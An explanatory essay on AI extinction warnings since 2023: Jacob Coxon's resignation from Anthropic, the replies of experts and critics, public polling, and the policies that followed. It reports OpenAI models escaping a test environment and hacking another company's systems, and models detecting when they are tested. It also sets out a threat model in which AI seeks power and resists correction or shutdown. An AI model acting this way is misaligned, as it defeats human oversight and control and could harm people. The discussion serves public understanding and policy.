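Since 2023, warnings that AI could kill everyone have become blunter, and more of them have come from people who work at the companies building it. The warning that spread furthest came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Polls over the next few weeks found that most Americans took the danger seriously, but most also distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Experts still disagree about the risk, and critics have raised objections that the warnings only partly address.

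### From a pause letter to a resignation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. No major company stopped, and four months later Musk announced his own AI company.

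In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. At the end of the month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. The statement asked for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it.

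In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand. Its new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

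In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

Coxon resigned on 8 September, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought "it could kill us all" before the end of the decade (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

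Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon. Marks wrote that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more worried.

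Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and had run safety work at the US government's centre for AI standards. That week he wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This was not strictly an extinction warning, because losing control of AI need not kill everyone, but it did give a timescale, which the 2023 statement had not.

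### What Coxon gave up

A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because someone who didn't mean what they said would lose a lot by sending it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares are theirs to keep. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

The strength of Coxon's resignation as evidence of his sincerity depends on how many times more likely researchers are to resign before their shares vest if they fear extinction than if they don't. To take invented numbers, if one in 50 of those who fear it would resign, and one in 500 of those who don't, then someone who had thought Coxon equally likely to be sincere or insincere should put the odds at 10 to 1 that he meant what he wrote. Such resignations can therefore be good evidence even if they are rare in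 both groups.

Several things weaken the signal. Outsiders don't know how much the shares were worth, and the dates come from Coxon himself. He also became famous overnight, which could help him greatly if he wanted a career as a campaigner. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though accusing the company of recklessness was unlikely to raise their price. But he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which meant also giving up a very well-paid career.

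Coxon could be entirely sincere and still be wrong. Sincerity removes one reason to discount his opinion, but it doesn't show how well a researcher in his position can judge the risk. The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 stopped their own experiments, which was clearer evidence of sincerity than Coxon gave, yet gene splicing turned out to be far safer than they had feared.

Much of the argument about Coxon conflated two claims that need different evidence. The first was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Coxon was well placed to know this, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that it was true of themselves and their colleagues. The second was that AI could in fact kill everyone, and Coxon's three years of pretraining models did not make him an authority on that.

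### Marketing, regulatory capture and distraction

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and calling an invention dangerous adds to the myth. He complains that journalists assumed the people making AI must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from.

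Ball is right that being good at building a technology is different from being good at forecasting its effects. But his own history of the idea undermines the claim that the industry imposed it. He traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as marketing. That charge fits better when a chief executive gives the warning while raising money.

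Some people have made nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings hurt the industry by turning the public against AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in August 2026 that he thought people disliked AI mainly because they already distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry, and that the best answer would be to deliver benefits such as curing cancer (quoted in Willison, 2026). The two complaints could both be right, since the same warning could impress investors and alarm everyone else. But a company that wanted to be popular would probably choose a different message.

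The charge of regulatory capture is that big companies talk about extinction to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting this. Meta was giving away its models at the time and had its own reasons to oppose strict rules. The charge is plausible for some proposals, such as licences for developers or an agreed slowdown among the leading companies. It fits the October 2025 statement badly, because the ban it called for would have stopped those companies from building what they were racing to build. A company can also have selfish reasons to want a rule against a real danger. DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, partly because the treaty would bind foreign competitors.

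Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. A poll taken after Coxon's resignation also suggests that weeks of headlines about uncontrollable AI had not made people forget about human misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Neither the experiments nor the poll measured whether politicians and editors give less attention to present harms, which is the more serious version of the complaint.

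### How would AI kill everyone?

Neither Coxon's post nor the 2023 statement explained how AI would cause extinction, and many people found the claim hard to assess for that reason. The usual argument, which AI safety researchers have set out at length elsewhere, has five steps:

1. Companies train AI systems to pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.
2. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a system may learn a goal that differs from the one its developers wanted.
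3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system has reason to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
4. If the system is better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off.
5. People lose control, and may die because the system takes resources they need or removes them as an obstacle.

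Some evidence supports the early steps. Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them. Tests would miss a bad goal in a system that behaves well only during them. The July incident showed that models can already act outside the limits their developers set.

There is much less evidence for the fourth step, which is where most sceptics start to disagree with the warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the objection in some detail in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He thinks Hubinger was really talking about AI agents, in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, records the result and prompts the model again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thinks they become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, put few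 checks on their actions and let them run unsupervised for days.

Newport expects such agents to do serious damage, but he doubts that they can become superintelligent, because the abilities of language models are uneven and more limited than companies suggest. He proposes that companies stop making this type of agent more powerful, which he believes would cost the companies almost nothing. He gives no figures to support this, and agents that can work for days without help are also more useful for ordinary jobs. His doubt about superintelligence is a forecast too, and it depends on how fast a quickly changing technology will improve.

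This is a much weaker position than Rowland and Molina were in when they warned about ozone in 1974. Chemists could measure each reaction in their theory in a laboratory, so they had only to argue about how much ozone would be lost. For AI, researchers have observed parts of the early steps, but nobody can test the last two without a system that might be dangerous. The warning about mirror bacteria has the same problem.

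A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" without engaging with any of these steps, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Richard Clarke advises asking whether critics dispute the data or just dismiss the warning. The official's response was poor by that test, although Coxon had offered very little data to dispute.

### What did he want anyone to do?

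In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) called Coxon's post vague. Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that fear without specifics would lead to terrible policy. Coxon mainly urged other researchers to think about what they were building and to call for different conditions. That gave ordinary readers nothing to act on, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages work about twice as well when they include a remedy.

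Lorenz also wanted proof of specific negligence, but Coxon was not quite alleging that. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, which no leaked email could prove. As Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told Forlini, Coxon was not revealing any secrets about either company. Forlini still saw some value in the post, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if the first one had not set a high standard of proof.

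The charge doesn't apply to the pause letter, the October 2025 statement or the July 2026 letter, each of which asked for something. Companies ignored the pause letter's clear request, but the executives it had failed to persuade supported the 2023 statement, which requested nothing. AI scientists have therefore had to choose between demanding the large sacrifices that would really slow AI development and getting the signatures that make a warning impressive. Berg's group mostly avoided this choice because Berg could ask for a small, specific delay that required little sacrifice.

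### Are they crying wolf?

People in AI have raised false alarms before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself beyond human control.

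Those were bad forecasts, but survival since 2023 is almost no evidence against the warnings about extinction. If the risk is 10 per cent a decade, spread evenly, the chance of surviving any three years is about 97 per cent. The chance of surviving the full decade is 90 per cent, and Hubinger would then look like an alarmist even though he was right about the odds.

Christiano has staked more of his reputation by warning about the very near term. How much depends on what he meant by a "meaningful" risk. If he meant 50 per cent, a few years without disaster would be twice as likely under a negligible risk as under the risk he claimed. If he meant 5 per cent, those years would be almost no evidence against him. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so reaching 2030 without a disaster wouldn't refute the claim. Critics will probably still cite the date against him,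 as they did with forecasters who gave deadlines for climate disaster.

### Why do they keep building it?

Newport was shocked that Hubinger and Marks said they might be building something that would kill everyone and showed no interest in stopping. He attributes this to ideology, because he thinks leaders such as Altman and Amodei see superintelligence as a god that will either heal or destroy the world, and themselves as its prophets.

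The Next Web gives the industry's usual explanation for continuing, which is that the risk is real but a less careful company will take the lead if one stops. This may be sincere, but it is also very convenient for anyone who would lose a fortune by stopping. Coxon thought this reasoning went too far, and described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped Anthropic's staff justify pressing on. The argument becomes weaker still when a careful company becomes less careful to keep up. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy that it had promised to keep whatever its rivals did.

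Staying in the job is poor evidence of whether someone believes in the danger, since a person who didn't would stay for the money and one who did might stay in the hope of reducing it. Members of the Franck committee were helping to build the atomic bomb when they warned against using it, and they correctly forecast an arms race. Still, the public has good reason to be angry with people who say they are taking this gamble on everyone's behalf. Coxon's stronger argument was that private companies should not decide alone whether to take it, which people can accept without believing any particular estimate of the risk.

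### Do other experts agree?

The agreement among Coxon's colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and they then spend years talking to one another, so the opinions of three safety researchers at one company are far from independent.

Broader surveys have found a wide spread of views. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other participants were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The researchers were evidently giving rough impressions, so their percentages, like Hubinger's, are not measurements.

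Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Seventy-eight per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the third step in the usual argument, and those least worried about AI tended to know least about such ideas.

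That could mean that many experts dismiss an argument they have never read, or that the people who read about AI safety are those who already worry. Field's sample was too small, and too dependent on who chose to reply, to show which explanation is right. His finding does suggest that part of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI will become, and that communicating probabilities better would not resolve that part.

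Most people can't judge arguments about AI extinction for themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because of concern about unintended consequences. That concern could make an AI scientist's warning more believable than a reassurance, because the warning fits what people already suspect. Views of AI scientists also depended less on politics than views of climate scientists did.

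### What the polls asked

Pollsters have worded their questions to Americans about AI very differently. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News eleven months before Coxon resigned, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Politico surveyed more than 2,000 in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the main result of that survey, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives the details. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and the Quinnipiac poll came out on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

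| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% "somewhat or very likely" |
| Politico, September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| CBS News, September 2026 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |
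| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

The polls' questions differ too much for the table to show a rise from 53 per cent before Coxon's post to 63 or 73 per cent after it. A person who gives extinction a 20 per cent chance might call it unlikely in YouGov's poll, moderate in Politico's and very concerning in Quinnipiac's, without changing their mind. Concern is especially hard to interpret, because people may be concerned about something they think is improbable if it would be bad enough. The AP-NORC question on pace did not mention extinction, so someone could answer "too fast" because of jobs or electricity bills.

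Older polls show how misleading such a trend can be. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The gap between those figures and the 53 per cent of October 2025 probably reflects the many people who think AI could someday threaten humanity but is not likely to destroy it, rather than a collapse in fear of extinction over two years.

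The polls on pace have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll gave a similar answer. Among Pew's respondents who did have a view, 75 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. It would therefore not be safe to conclude from these two polls that Coxon's warning changed nothing, or that it made people calmer.

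The best evidence of a change comes from one pollster comparing its own results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The overall rise may be real, but it has occurred among liberals, not conservatives.

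The partisan gap was also visible after Coxon resigned. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. AI is still much less divisive than climate change, but scientists may be losing the chance to warn about it without seeming to take a political side.

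Most people distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in them, 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Yet only 26 per cent told Politico that those leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. The two results are compatible, since people often believe someone they distrust when that person admits to something bad. Distrust may even increase the fear, because a dangerous machine is more frightening when the people who control it might not be honest about it.

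### Why this warning spread

Most of the people who had given Coxon's warning before him were more senior, but his post got more than 150 million views within two days. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that the world was "in peril", and his post got about 1 million. A view is counted when a post appears on a screen, so these figures measure attention rather than belief.

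Coxon's post already had over 115 million views when Axios published the story about the shares he gave up, so they can't explain the first wave of attention. Giving them up may have helped him keep people's attention during the interviews that followed.

Hubinger's reply probably mattered more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says it made the warning vastly more explosive. Companies can usually dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled, but here a senior employee publicly agreed with the critic and added a number. Plain language must also have helped. "It could kill us all" needs no explanation, while Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes Sharma's letter as full of poetry.

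Lichtenberg emphasises how much the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly amazed by it. By 2026 many Americans were angry about AI data centres because they feared higher electricity bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that early that year 49 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones in their area and 21 per cent supported it. In May, 65 per cent told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs. People who already disliked AI companies would have been more willing to believe that the companies were reckless. Forlini adds that the July incident had given them an example of AI behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

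But the July letter also came after the incident, when data centres were just as unpopular. Its more than 1,100 signers, some far more senior than Coxon, asked for a policy, yet politicians gave it no comparable response. So public opinion may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough. Coxon's post involved one person giving up a job, a blunt sentence about death and a public argument among colleagues, all of which suit social media better than a petition does.

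Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as large accounts happening to share a post in its first hour. If so, a nearly identical resignation a month earlier might have gone unnoticed, and the size of the audience is no reason to think Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike, Sharma or Hinton.

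## What policy have the AI warnings produced?

By December 2026, AI extinction warnings had contributed to at least two American state laws, part of a European law and several sets of voluntary promises. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on the most advanced AI. No government had adopted a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence, the strongest measures proposed in the warnings.

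A policy that follows a warning may have other causes. The best evidence that the warning contributed is that an official quoted it, or that a campaigner who issued it then helped to write the law. Similar wording in the policy and the warning is also fairly good evidence. Timing alone is weak evidence, because governments now announce something about AI almost every month.

| Measure | Binding on AI companies? | Closest link to extinction warnings |
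|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | No | The host quoted one |
| US executive order, 2023 | Partly, until 2025 | Its wording on AI that evades control |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | A leader quoted a warning during negotiations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | People who issued a warning sponsored its predecessor |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes, from 2027 | Its final text resembles SB 53 |
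| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Weak, since it concerns cyberattacks |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Timing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Timing |

### A summit and an executive order

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. The link between the two is clear, because Sunak read the statement out in a speech that October, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they committed to little beyond further meetings.

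The summit's most lasting result was a British institute that tests companies' models, now called the AI Security Institute. The extinction statement can't be the only reason the institute exists, because it grew out of a taskforce that Sunak had given £100 million in April, a month before the statement.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on AI, two days before the summit. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The order's definition of a risky model included one that could escape human control by deception, a worry that came from AI safety researchers.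 But much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, issues that other campaigners had pressed.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). In July he issued another to speed up data centre construction, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Biden's order had neither an act of Congress behind it nor an industry that had already adapted, both of which had protected the ban on CFCs in spray cans.

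### Why California's governor vetoed one bill and signed another

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

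Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI could do.

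A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It too applies only to the largest models, and most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not meet his first objection. The main change is that it costs companies less. It drops the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown switch requirement and special liability. It requires companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million. As with CFCs, the cheaper rule passed, though Newsom also had more evidence by then, from an expert group he had set up after the veto.

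The extinction warnings influenced the text of SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

New York also scaled back its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and to cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

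The European Union's AI Act is harder to attribute to the warnings. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models largely because ChatGPT had drawn so much attention to them. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, during the negotiations. The final text also lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the largest models should consider.

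### The order that shrank from 90 days to 30

Trump's government partly returned to testing in 2026. In May it made voluntary agreements with several developers to examine new models before release, according to the consultancy EY. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine each model. Trump cancelled the signing scheduled for 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June asked for up to 30 days and left participation voluntary. PPC Land attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI.

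Warnings about extinction had little influence on this order. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) justifies the order as a way to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces it to new models that were good at hacking.

### Congress and Westminster after Coxon

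Coxon's post in September immediately changed what politicians said. Reuters reported within two days, in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), that American lawmakers were calling for new rules because of the post. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), Solender counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who wanted urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

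Much of what lawmakers proposed already existed. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would create a federal programme to assess AI. In their letter, they gave a different reason for urgency, writing that AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, dates from July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

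None of this reached a vote in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time on a bill about data centres. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and that other Republicans also questioned the AI executives' motives.

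There was also a little evidence of backfire. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because its members could study the subject instead.

The British government acted before Coxon's post, and for a different reason. On 7 September, a day earlier, the minister for AI told Parliament what the government was doing about agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. The push for a ban had also begun without Coxon. On the day he resigned, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both countries.

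A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the British bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan, 2026). When a peer asked about international rules for superintelligence, a minister answered that existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). Oversight at that stage does little about a model that escapes before its release. In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed what the law lacked, including powers to examine models, compel incident reports and stop a dangerous system (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

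### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four things, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists:

1. an outside auditor to check that its controls on AI work as intended
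2. an independent committee of its board to receive the auditors' reports
3. controls on what its models can do, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
4. an internal team to make sure all this is working

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and its text refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start" and that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

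The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, which the White House published (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditing had been done.

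Outside audits still go beyond what SB 53 requires, and California dropped them after the veto. But the auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The accord gives them no power to decide that a model is too dangerous to build, which was the concern behind the extinction warnings.

### Paris, the United Nations and Beijing

International responses have been weaker still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November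 2026).

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who can convene governments but can't make them agree, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, may matter more. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In his September post, Trump had said that China would do nothing to stand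 in AI's way. The essay is still only talk, but it weakens that American argument against rules. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Rival causes

The summer's hacking incidents explain the 2026 measures better than the extinction warnings do. Hawley, Blumenthal and the British minister all cited the incidents, and the accord's promise about unintended access describes what OpenAI's models had just done. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The incidents can't explain the 2023 summit or the 2025 state laws, because both came earlier.

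Warnings may also have changed how officials reacted to incidents. Three years of hearing that AI might escape human control probably made them more likely to see an AI breaking out of a test as the start of something worse, rather than as an ordinary security fault. Governments reacted to the ozone hole in a similar way, because chemists had already told them what CFCs might do. Nobody has tested whether this happened with AI. The incidents also made it easy to settle for a less demanding remedy. Better monitoring is a sensible response to hacking, but it may do little about a system that can evade it.

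Anger over data centres has moved politicians more directly. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in Lichtenberg. That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, acted to pause or restrict building. Trump announced the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, at an event where he also defended rapid construction. He and the industry were both unpopular and had reason to look responsible. That could explain why they held a ceremony, but it doesn't explain why the document concentrates on auditors and hacking.

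Competition with China explains most of what governments have not done. Trump gave it as his reason for rejecting the 90-day draft in May. Company interests explain much of the rest. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a bet that companies can largely police themselves while Washington removes obstacles for them. Neither Congress nor the White House has tried to compel the companies, so it is hard to know what they would have accepted under more pressure.

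The extinction warnings therefore probably influenced policy most before 2026, when they gave officials the idea of loss of control, which then appeared in speeches and legal definitions.

### When a warning becomes evidence in court

Warnings from company leaders have contributed to a lawsuit, a risk that university scientists seldom face when they issue warnings. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

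To win a suit, the subscribers will need evidence beyond speeches, because American law forbids an agreement, and executives can share an opinion without making one. Even so, the threat of such a suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination that a slowdown would require.

In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued for nearly the opposite reason. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's law against unfair business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the non-profits cited company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. A judge may hesitate to stop an industry on such general grounds, but a company that has said its product might kill everyone can hardly claim it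 was unaware of the risk.

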